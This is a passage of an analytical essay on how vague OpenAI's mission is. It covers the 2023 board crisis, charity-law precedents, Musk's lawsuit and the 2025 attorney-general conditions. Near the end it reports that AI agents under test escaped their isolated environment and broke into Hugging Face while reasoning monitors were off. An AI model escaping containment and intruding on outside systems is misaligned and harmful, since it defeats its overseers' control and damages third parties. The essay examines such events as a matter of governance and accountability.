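The board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other three were outsiders who held no shares in it: Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. The board could dismiss the chief executive. Neither the staff nor Microsoft could dismiss a director, but the staff could resign and Microsoft could hire them.

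### Five days in November

*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field) reports that Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document dismissing Altman on November 16, 2023. When OpenAI (2023) announced the decision the next day, the board said it had dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his seat on the board and resigned from the company. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, learned of the dismissal one minute before the public did, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023).

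Altman's allies spent the weekend trying to get him back. On Sunday, November 19, the directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. On Monday, November 20, the staff sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. By the end of the day, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed it, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Reports from earlier that day put the number at around 500.

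Sutskever also signed the employees' letter, a day after signing a board memo that defended the dismissal. On November 21 the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed with two new directors, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers.

### "Consistent with the mission"

Between the dismissal and the letter, the directors met OpenAI's executives. Sutskever testified about the meeting in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit. The executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever couldn't recall her exact words but thought she had put it "even more directly than that".

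The staff gave a shorter version in their letter, quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. They wrote that the directors had told the leadership team that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Their account matches Sutskever's in substance, but it omits that Toner was responding to the executives' own appeal to the mission. It also attributes her reply to the whole board, though Sutskever, who was a member, testified that his own answer at the time "was definitely 'No'".

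Toner has said that she was responding to a company lawyer. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that the lawyer told her that dismissing Altman might bring the company down, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties, the legal duties a director owes, if she didn't resign at once. Toner called this an intimidation tactic. According to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*, her point was that the for-profit arm wasn't "by definition" necessary for the nonprofit's mission. Her account and Sutskever's differ over who provoked the remark, although the lawyer may have been at the same meeting.

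Toner's remark that the company's destruction can be consistent with the mission implies only that the mission doesn't always require the company to survive, not that destroying it that week would have been a good idea. Sutskever accepted the general point, since he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which he would have agreed with her. They may therefore have understood the mission in the same way and disagreed about whether the circumstances were extreme enough.

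Microsoft's offer also weakened the case for letting OpenAI collapse to prevent a catastrophe. If nearly all the employees moved to Microsoft, much of their work would continue there, without a nonprofit board that could stop it. So by Sunday night, people who feared catastrophe had a good reason to keep OpenAI alive, as did people who didn't want a few large companies to control AI.

Both sides kept appealing to the mission during and after the crisis. Sutskever's remark to the staff comes from *OpenAI's alignment problem*, which the journalist Casey Newton wrote for Platformer before the outcome was known.

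| When | Who | How they used the mission |
|---|---|---|
| November 17 | The board, announcing the dismissal | It remained "fully committed to serving this mission" and thought new leadership was necessary |
| November 18 | Sutskever, speaking to the staff | The dismissal was needed "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity" |
| November 19 | The board, in a memo to the staff | The dismissal was "the only path to advance and defend the mission" |
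| November 20 | The staff, in their letter | The way the board had acted "undermined our mission and company" |
| December | Toner, in an interview | The aim was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission" |

Nobody in the table misquoted the mission. The staff wrote of "our mission and company" as though anything that hurt one would hurt the other, but Toner thought one could be hurt without the other. The mission's promise that AGI will benefit humanity doesn't mention a company, so neither side could use it to prove the other wrong.

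### Why the directors dismissed Altman

If different readings of the mission had caused the break, we'd expect the directors to have dismissed Altman over a decision those readings disagree on, such as how fast to release new models. Some employees concluded from Sutskever's remark on November 18 that this was what had happened, but most of the later evidence suggests that the directors dismissed Altman because they distrusted him.

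The new board's special committee hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the directors and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

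OpenAI published the summary but not the full findings, and on the same day the new board declared its full confidence in Altman. The board had an obvious interest in closing the matter. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, former director Shivon Zilis later testified that she was troubled by how little the public had learned about what really happened.

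However, Toner agrees with the summary on this point, and she had good reason to dispute it if it was false. After leaving the board, she wrote that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" and had been concerned about their ability to supervise the company. During the crisis, Shear and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had both ruled out a disagreement about safety as the cause.

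Testimony at the 2026 trial was similar. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner spoke of "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause. She said she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Other complaints concerned Altman's interest in an OpenAI investment fund and his alleged claim that one director wanted Toner to resign, which that director denied. Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy.

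Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. At the directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. At the trial he said that this conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). If he was right, directors holding any of the four readings of the mission could have wanted Altman gone.

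The memo is better evidence that Sutskever distrusted Altman than that Altman lied. Much of it came from Murati, and Sutskever admitted that he hadn't checked her accounts with the other people involved. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Distrust is also hard to separate completely from concern about safety. A director who fears a catastrophe depends on the chief executive to tell her what the models can do, so an evasive answer may alarm her much more than it would a director who mainly wants the company to grow. McCauley said she had worried about the board's oversight at a time when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". A broad mission may therefore have contributed indirectly to the crisis by bringing together people who needed different amounts of candor from the chief executive.

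One quarrel came close to being about the mission. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticized the hype around ChatGPT and praised Anthropic for delaying its own chatbot, Claude, to avoid adding to it. Altman objected, and so did Sutskever, who considered the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI and at one point supported removing her from the board. A month later Sutskever and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman, so the vote didn't simply have the same sides as the quarrel.

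The explanation based on trust fits less well with a text message Murati sent Altman during the crisis. She told him that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just didn't want his "hand on agi". She was summarizing their position in the middle of a negotiation, and directors who thought Altman was dishonest would not have wanted him in charge of AGI anyway. Still, the message suggests that their concerns went beyond ordinary complaints about a manager.

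Altman's alleged conflicting statements to colleagues may have done more to start the crisis than the ambiguity of the mission's wording. In recorded testimony quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Murati said that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person". Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and a fellow researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. If so, Altman treated his colleagues much as someone who sets a broad goal treats its supporters, letting each come away satisfied. This can work until people compare what they were told, as Murati and Sutskever did.

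### What the directors owed the company

The wording mattered more once the dispute had begun, because the directors then had to decide whether they could let the company fail rather than reverse their decision. The lawyer argued on the assumption that a director must protect the company, whereas Toner believed her duty was to the mission, whatever happened to the company.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, gave some support to Toner's side. He told the jury that a nonprofit's directors owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, and may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing that mission. But a director who accepted this could still have thought humanity would be better off if OpenAI survived under Altman. Newton considered the board responsible for both the mission and the institution. He thought history might judge it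 a good steward of the mission, but that it had "failed entirely" as a steward of the institution.

OpenAI's Charter didn't cover this situation. In Hart's terms, the board had residual control over whatever the documents left out. But authority to interpret the documents also depends on other people recognizing it, and the staff no longer did. They wrote that the directors were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI".

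The directors might have won back some of that recognition by explaining themselves. They gave no public example of Altman's lack of candor, and InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes the staff's complaint that the directors had "never provided any written evidence". *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that even Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing. The staff had heard that the dismissal was essential to the mission and that it had nothing to do with safety, but they hadn't been told the actual reason. During those five days, this vague explanation probably hurt the directors more than the mission's wording did.

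Murati could have filled in some of the gaps, since many of the complaints had come from her. Toner testified that Murati showed no interest in telling her team this. According to Toner, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati was the first to sign the staff's letter. She testified that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a trustworthy process.

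### Would a more exact mission have changed the outcome?

Suppose OpenAI's documents had said that the board must dismiss a chief executive who misleads it, and must let the company collapse rather than take him back. Toner would have had a much better answer to the lawyer. New employees would have known the rule when they joined, and a few might have gone elsewhere. If the directors had proved that Altman misled them, Brockman and the others could hardly have called the decision a betrayal of the mission.

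The staff could still have left. The 747 people who signed made up 97 percent of the workforce. To keep even half of it, the directors would have needed at least 362 of the signers to stay. An exact rule might have persuaded some of them, particularly if the directors had also published their evidence, but Microsoft was offering them all jobs under the manager they wanted.

The signatures do overstate how many people would have left. The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign", which committed them to nothing, and the directors were at first prepared to find out how many meant it. People also signed for different reasons. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Toner later said, as Gizmodo reports, that the company's valuation mattered to employees and that they were told the only alternative to Altman's return was the end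 of OpenAI. Employees could sign out of concern for their shares or for humanity, so we can't infer from the letter how they understood the mission.

Microsoft also had leverage, as one would expect from resource dependence theory. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said during the crisis that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Field and Lopatto report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* that he explained at the trial that he meant OpenAI's computing power, the products built on its models, and the service that gives customers access to them. He had wanted to reassure everyone that things wouldn't "crumble" if OpenAI disappeared. Microsoft could accept either Altman's return or the transfer of his staff, so the directors had little to bargain with.

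The directors also considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that they discussed this with Anthropic on the weekend after the dismissal, and that Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He was very unhappy with the idea, but recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. He said the talks soon ended because Anthropic saw practical obstacles. In a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, Toner denied arranging the call and disagreed that directors other than Sutskever had supported a merger. She testified at the trial that a merger was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", which is compatible with her denial. A merger probably wouldn't have solved the directors' main problem, since the staff could have refused to work for Anthropic too.

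Clear rules for dismissing a chief executive might have helped more than a clearer mission. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without warning the people most affected, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever also thought the process was rushed, and blamed the directors' inexperience. But a rule requiring them to hear Altman first would have warned him, and Sutskever had kept his memo from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

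The outcome fits the cynical view that power decides. By November 22, a new board was in place and Altman had his job back, though the mission hadn't changed since November 16. D'Angelo, who had signed the dismissal, was on the board that unanimously endorsed Altman the following March. But OpenAI's documents still mattered. Investors with billions of dollars at stake had no vote on the directors and had to look for grounds to sue them. Without the nonprofit structure, the directors probably couldn't have dismissed Altman against the investors' wishes.

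### The quieter departures

OpenAI had already lost an important group of people in 2020, with much less drama. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left that year and went on to start Anthropic with five other former OpenAI leaders, according to Ortutay and O'Brien.

Sutskever's memo describes an earlier conflict that was at least partly about power. Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought these conditions were unfair and blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. The memo doesn't establish why Amodei's group left, and its evidence came largely from Murati, but it suggests that the split wasn't purely a dispute about how to benefit humanity.

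When the group left, OpenAI didn't have to settle whose idea of the mission was right, and it kept operating normally. But the split was bad for anyone who feared a race to build AGI, because OpenAI now had a capable rival. Newton cites a report in The Atlantic that OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 largely because it feared that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. One of the directors' later complaints against Altman was that he hadn't told the board about that launch.

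More people left in 2024. Jan Leike, who jointly led the Superalignment team, resigned in May. The team's job was to find ways of keeping highly capable AI under human control. According to Fortune (2024), Leike said that management had no intention of giving the team the resources it had promised. He joined Anthropic within weeks. Sutskever also left in May, to start a company called Safe Superintelligence. He testified that he left because he had "a big new vision", not because of a dispute.

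OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team that year, as well as another team that prepared for the risks of AGI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI readiness, joined the company in 2021, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She testified in May 2026 that OpenAI's mission had attracted her, and that she had watched the company move from research towards commercial products. OpenAI offered members of the disbanded teams a chance to find other jobs there, but she saw none that would let her continue her work. She said that without that kind of work, the mission "would be difficult to achieve".

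During cross-examination, a lawyer asked whether she understood that developing AI requires enormous computing power, of the kind Microsoft supplies. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Someone who thinks OpenAI must reach AGI before a less careful developer does would disagree, because products and partners pay for the computing power. These two views therefore divide people over how much money and computing power to give safety research. The idea that broad goals postpone disputes fits these departures better than it fits Altman's dismissal.

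Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness because her account helped their case, but Leike had publicly made a similar complaint two years earlier. Neither had the leverage of Altman's supporters in 2023. OpenAI could replace a few dozen safety researchers or do without them, so it didn't have to change its plans to keep them.

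## Can courts and regulators give "benefit humanity" a definite meaning?

The safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 could only stop working for it. A court can order a charity to follow its purpose, and a state attorney general can ask for such an order, so the law might settle what "benefit humanity" means where staff and directors couldn't. No judge has yet ruled on what the phrase requires of OpenAI. The attorneys general of Delaware and California came closest in 2025, when they set conditions on its restructuring, but those conditions dealt mainly with who makes decisions and which reasons those people may consider.

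### How charity law treats a broad purpose

Courts have long worried about very broad purposes. In the 1804 English case *Morice v Bishop of Durham*, a woman had left money for the bishop to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he approved of. The court refused to enforce the gift, and her relatives received the money. The gift had no specific beneficiary, such as a nephew, who could complain if the bishop misspent it, and its wording was so broad that a judge could hardly have said what counted as misspending.

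Charities don't need named beneficiaries, but their purposes must be charitable in the legal sense, and "benevolence and liberality" also covered purposes that were not. English judges later grouped charitable purposes under four headings: relieving poverty, advancing education, advancing religion, and other purposes that benefit the community. American law uses similar categories. An extremely broad purpose can therefore be valid, as long as everything it allows is charitable. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation helps to meet this test by banning private gain, and the state accepted the corporation without requiring a definition of "benefit".

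Directors of a nonprofit must stay faithful to its purpose, which lawyers often call the duty of obedience. Suppose a charity whose purpose is to benefit humanity can spend $10 million on malaria treatment, on computer chips for research or on a house for its chief executive. A court would stop the directors from buying the house. It would normally let them choose between malaria treatment and chips, because both could plausibly benefit humanity and judges are reluctant to overrule careful, good-faith decisions. When the purpose is this broad, it is much easier to prove that directors took something for themselves than that they misunderstood the purpose.

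The state's attorney general can usually bring such a case. Other directors can often sue too, as can people with a special interest in the charity. Traditionally, donors couldn't sue just because they had given money, although the Uniform Trust Code, a model law from 2000 that many states have adopted, allows someone who creates a charitable trust to enforce it. These limits protect charities from being sued by anyone who dislikes a decision. They have an odd result for OpenAI, because an official elected by Delaware's voters represents people everywhere in court. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's are "all of humanity".

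### The Buck Trust and the Barnes Foundation

When a charitable purpose fails, a court can redirect the money to a similar one under a power called cy-près, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible". For example, a charity for victims of a disease that no longer exists could ask the court to let it help people with a related illness. Traditionally, a charity had to show that its purpose had become illegal, impossible or impracticable. The Uniform Trust Code added wastefulness as a ground.

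Beryl Buck died in 1975 and left most of her estate to help the needy and support other charitable work in Marin County, California, where she lived. The San Francisco Foundation, which made grants across the Bay Area, was to distribute the money. Buck's shares in a small oil company were worth roughly $10 million when she died, but Shell bought the company in 1979, and by the mid-1980s the trust held several hundred million dollars. Marin was one of the richest counties in the country, and in 1984 the foundation asked a court for permission to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. It argued that Buck would have wanted this if she had known how large the gift would become.

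The county and California's attorney general opposed the request. The foundation agreed to resign as trustee during a long trial in 1986, and that August the Marin County Superior Court ruled against changing the terms. The court reasoned that cy-près is for purposes that can no longer be carried out, and that a purpose doesn't fail just because the money would do more good elsewhere. Marin still had needy people, so the money stayed there. Some of it later paid for a research institute on aging in Marin, though the institute's discoveries could help people anywhere.

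The Barnes Foundation's terms were even more specific, yet its trustees were able to change them. Albert Barnes founded it in 1922 as a school near Philadelphia and filled its gallery with paintings by Renoir, Cézanne and Matisse. The terms required every picture to stay exactly where it hung after he and his wife died. By 2002 the foundation was running out of money. Three large charities offered to help it raise $150 million if it moved the gallery into Philadelphia and enlarged its board.

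Judge Stanley Ott of the Montgomery County Orphans' Court first demanded evidence that less drastic changes, such as selling other property, wouldn't save the school. He approved the move in December 2004 under a doctrine called deviation, which lets a court change how a charity operates to preserve its purpose. The new building opened in 2012 and reproduced the arrangement of the old rooms.

Ott also complained that the attorney general's office had backed the foundation before the hearing and had done little more than assist the foundation's lawyers in court. That left three students to argue against the move. Ott had let them take part only as friends of the court, and Pennsylvania's highest court later held that one of them had no right to appeal. So few people may be able to defend a charity's terms in court if the attorney general agrees with those who want to change them.

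Buck's trustees lost partly because it is easy to tell whether a grant is inside Marin. "Benefit humanity" sets no such clear boundary, so OpenAI could move from publishing research to selling software, or from software to curing diseases, without leaving its stated purpose. It would also rarely need cy-près, since benefiting humanity won't become impossible as long as people exist. The San Francisco Foundation had to ask a judge before spending money in Oakland, and the judge then had to decide what Buck's words meant. A board with a purpose as broad as OpenAI's can change direction without asking a court, so judges get few chances to interpret that purpose.

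The Barnes case is closer to the argument over OpenAI's structure. Barnes specified an end, teaching people about art, and the means, a fixed arrangement in a particular building. The court gave up one of the means to save the end. OpenAI's lawyers made a similar argument at Musk's trial when they said, according to The Decoder, that the restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind. But Ott could judge fairly clearly from the foundation's accounts whether the school would survive without the move. Whether humanity needs OpenAI to keep up with Google depends on how one reads the mission, and for someone who mainly fears a race, falling behind might even serve the mission.

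### What Musk asked the court to decide

Musk's case gave a court a chance to interpret the mission. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, claimed that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), his lawyer Steven Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos. An expert witness traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. Musk wanted any damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman to be removed from the board.

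OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations had no conditions attached. Conditions on a gift can create a trust for a particular purpose, as Buck's will did. Without them, the gift joins the charity's general funds. The charity must still use it for its own purpose, but the donor has no more right than a stranger to say what that purpose requires. If OpenAI was right, Musk's understanding of the mission in 2015 had no special legal weight, however sincere. Both sides could quote the founders' emails to support their position on whether there were conditions.

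David Schizer, the nonprofit expert who testified for Musk, went further than anyone else at the trial in saying what the mission requires. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer said that safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission and that a board shouldn't tolerate such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

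If a court accepted this, "benefits all of humanity" would include at least a duty to check for danger before a release. But that duty is much narrower than a duty to be cautious, because two directors could both insist on the review, read the same results and disagree about whether to release the model. Schizer was also giving an opinion about how nonprofits normally behave, based on facts that Molo still had to prove. Musk's lawyers had paid Schizer an estimated $300,000 or more.

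Schizer also criticized Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 and the 2025 restructuring, saying the nonprofit had given up a great deal without properly assessing what it would get in return. One of Microsoft's lawyers pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it couldn't afford to pursue. Schizer replied that it could have had more money. Neither of them had to say what the money was for. Courts find this kind of question easier because an accountant can estimate whether a charity sold something too cheaply without knowing what would benefit humanity.

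The advisory verdict of May 18, 2026, which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted, depended on whether Musk had sued within the three-year limit for breach of a charitable trust. He sued in August 2024. OpenAI argued that the time had run out because he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and it had created its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach wasn't complete, or at least not known to him, until the 2023 investment removed the caps on investors' profits.

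The date of a breach depends partly on what was promised. If OpenAI had promised to have no investors, it broke the promise in 2019. If it had promised only to limit their profits, it broke the promise in 2023. A gradual departure from a broad goal may have no obvious date. A donor can sue early, when the organization can still say that each step serves the mission, or wait until the change is unmistakable and risk missing the deadline to sue.

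Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the verdict would create "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Winning an appeal over the time limit would probably only revive his claims, and another jury or judge would still have to decide whether his gifts had created a trust, and for what purpose.

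### The conditions of October 2025

By the time of the trial, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, had reviewed OpenAI's restructuring. In December 2024 OpenAI had proposed a company that would run the business and a separate nonprofit that would fund work on health care, education and science. After discussions with the attorneys general, it agreed in 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that a federal judge had meanwhile refused Musk's request to block the conversion. In late October Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object, subject to written conditions.

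The six conditions below come from the agreement that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI. Delaware imposed similar ones. "The company" here means the new public benefit corporation.

| Condition | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | They can't give weight to investors' profits | What the mission requires, and which issues concern safety and security |
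| A committee of the nonprofit must approve the company's actions on safety and security, and can halt a release | Who has the final say on a dangerous model | How much danger is too much |
| The company must publish OpenAI's Charter as its principles for carrying out the mission | OpenAI can't quietly withdraw the Charter | What "safe" and "value-aligned" mean in it |
| The nonprofit appoints the company's directors | Who chooses the people in charge | Whether those people will put the mission first |
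| The company must report every year on its progress toward the mission | The public gets a regular account | How to measure progress |
| The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to change the company's mission | The attorney general has time to object | Which changes would be acceptable |

The first condition is the most important, because it suspends the directors' usual duty to balance the public benefit against shareholders' interests. Suppose OpenAI has a new model that could help criminals break into computers. Delaying it for six months would cost investors $2 billion and would let a less careful rival release a similar model first. The directors have to ignore the $2 billion. They may still consider the rival, since staying ahead of less careful developers can be seen as part of the mission. Two directors could therefore both obey the rule while one votes to delay the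 model because it is dangerous and the other votes to release it because the rival's will be worse.

The condition does restrict people who read the mission as sharing AI's financial gains. The nonprofit holds about 26 percent of the company, so a director might argue that an early release would make money for humanity. But the directors may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders" in these decisions, and the nonprofit is a stockholder, so the condition on its face rules out that argument.

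Someone also has to decide whether an issue concerns safety and security, because if it doesn't, the directors go back to the ordinary balancing. A defect that lets users build a weapon clearly qualifies, but a contract with the military or a campaign against a new law might not. The agreement defines the safety committee's authority by referring to a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on September 15, 2024. OpenAI hasn't published that resolution.

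The attorneys general had several aims of their own. California's first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in the state, and the agreement opens by mentioning the jobs and tax revenue the company brings. Bonta said the concessions would "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The agreement doesn't explain that purpose beyond repeating that the mission in OpenAI's certificate stays the same.

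### What former employees objected to

Former OpenAI employees were among the strongest opponents of the restructuring. In April 2025, twelve of them asked to file a brief in Musk's case. They wrote that OpenAI had told its staff the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission and had cited that control to recruit people. Page Hedley, another former employee, helped organize Not For Private Gain's letters urging the attorneys general to block the plan.

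OpenAI (2025) rejected such criticism in a May 2025 letter to Bonta answering a petition against the restructuring. It wrote that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations" and that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

Hedley told Obsolete, in *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, that the rule on safety decisions and the committee's power to halt a release were two "silver linings" of the deal. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan but still "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". Under the old structure, the mission came before profit in every decision, but now it does so only in decisions about safety and security, which leaves out lobbying, for example.

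The nonprofit had also given up two things that made the old mission more definite. Caps on investors' profits had reserved any enormous gains for humanity, and OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit itself would govern AGI once it existed. It is fairly easy to check whether a company has kept a profit cap, whatever "benefit" means. The restructuring therefore removed some of the few terms that didn't depend on interpreting the mission.

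Not For Private Gain also raised concerns about the people who would apply the conditions. Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they appoint themselves to it. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in a year. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises tenfold within 15 years, which might tempt it to favor speed. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI didn't answer the outlet's questions about how it would keep the nonprofit independent.

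Sitting on both boards doesn't necessarily make a director disloyal to the mission, and a nonprofit board that knew nothing about the business would supervise it badly. The attorneys general tried to reduce the conflict by requiring annual training and at least two directors who serve only the nonprofit. The first was Zico Kolter, who leads the safety committee. The second, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year. The other nine directors still served on both boards.

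Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had resisted. Without knowing which models these were or what worried the committee, outsiders can't tell how it understands the mission.

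### The disappearance of "safely"

Weeks after the restructuring, OpenAI released a tax filing for 2024 with a much shorter mission statement. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reproduced the wording from each year's filing. The article wrongly claims that "safely" had appeared in every earlier filing. By its own list, the word appears only in those for 2022 and 2023, though all the earlier filings mentioned "safe AI technology" in some form.

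| Tax years | Main aim | On safety | On money | On distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2020 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity | Help the world build "safe AI technology" | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | Develop and deploy "safe AI technology" | The same | The same |
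| 2022 and 2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | The same as in 2021 | The same | The same |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Press coverage focused on safety, but the new version also dropped the independence from financial return and the promise of even distribution. An early promise to share plans openly was already gone by the 2020 filing. Each of these phrases was one that supporters of a particular reading could quote. Supporters of all four readings can accept the phrase that remains.

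Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who noticed the change, thinks it shows that OpenAI now puts profit above safety. He warned that without the word "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". OpenAI said when it announced the restructuring plan that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal", which was benefiting humanity. OpenAI still mentions safety in the description of its mission on its website.

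OpenAI's answer is hard to disprove because nearly any change in approach can serve a goal this broad. The Charter had already used the shorter wording in 2018, so the filing is weak evidence of a sudden change of priorities, though it does show that OpenAI chose the least specific wording it had.

Ebrahim's point about accountability is only partly right. A tax filing describes the mission to the public, but the attorneys general tied their conditions to the certificate of incorporation, which legally defines it. Delaware's announcement lists "the safe development and distribution" of AGI as one way to pursue the mission. The safety conditions also bind the directors whether or not the mission statement mentions safety. However, they require the directors to judge safety issues by the mission alone, so a mission that mentioned safety would have given them more guidance.

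### Did the attorneys general define the goal?

The attorneys general mostly settled who decides and left the goal undefined. Their one substantive choice was to exclude investors' interests from decisions about safety. Like the ban on private gain, this narrows the mission without choosing between its readings. Jennings seemed to lean towards the reading about catastrophe when she referred to OpenAI's "public safety mission", but in the same announcement she praised AI's potential to bring information to underserved communities, which fits the reading about access. She didn't say which should take priority if they conflict.

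Specifying who has the authority to decide is still useful. In November 2023 the authority of OpenAI's directors collapsed within days because the staff and Microsoft no longer recognized it. Now a committee has a written right to stop a release, a state official can ask how it used that right, and OpenAI and California have agreed to take disputes over the state's conditions to the San Francisco Superior Court. If the attorney general accused the directors of ignoring the mission in a safety decision, a judge might have to interpret the mission. Staff could still resign in protest, but they would find it harder to claim that nobody had the authority to act.

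In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain questioned whether OpenAI had considered only the mission, and whether anyone had told the safety committee about earlier escapes. On June 27, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The rule about considering only the mission applies to directors, but engineers make choices like this one and may never ask a director.

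Delaware responded by serving OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). In California, Bonta sued the nonprofit and the company on November 15, but he didn't base the suit on OpenAI's failure to benefit humanity. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisances, which also apply to businesses with no charitable mission.

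The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, although a year earlier it had promised California "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". OpenAI has admitted that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning weren't running during the tests in question. A judge can compare that admission with OpenAI's public claims about its oversight without having to decide what benefits humanity.

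## Do deliberately vague treaties hold?

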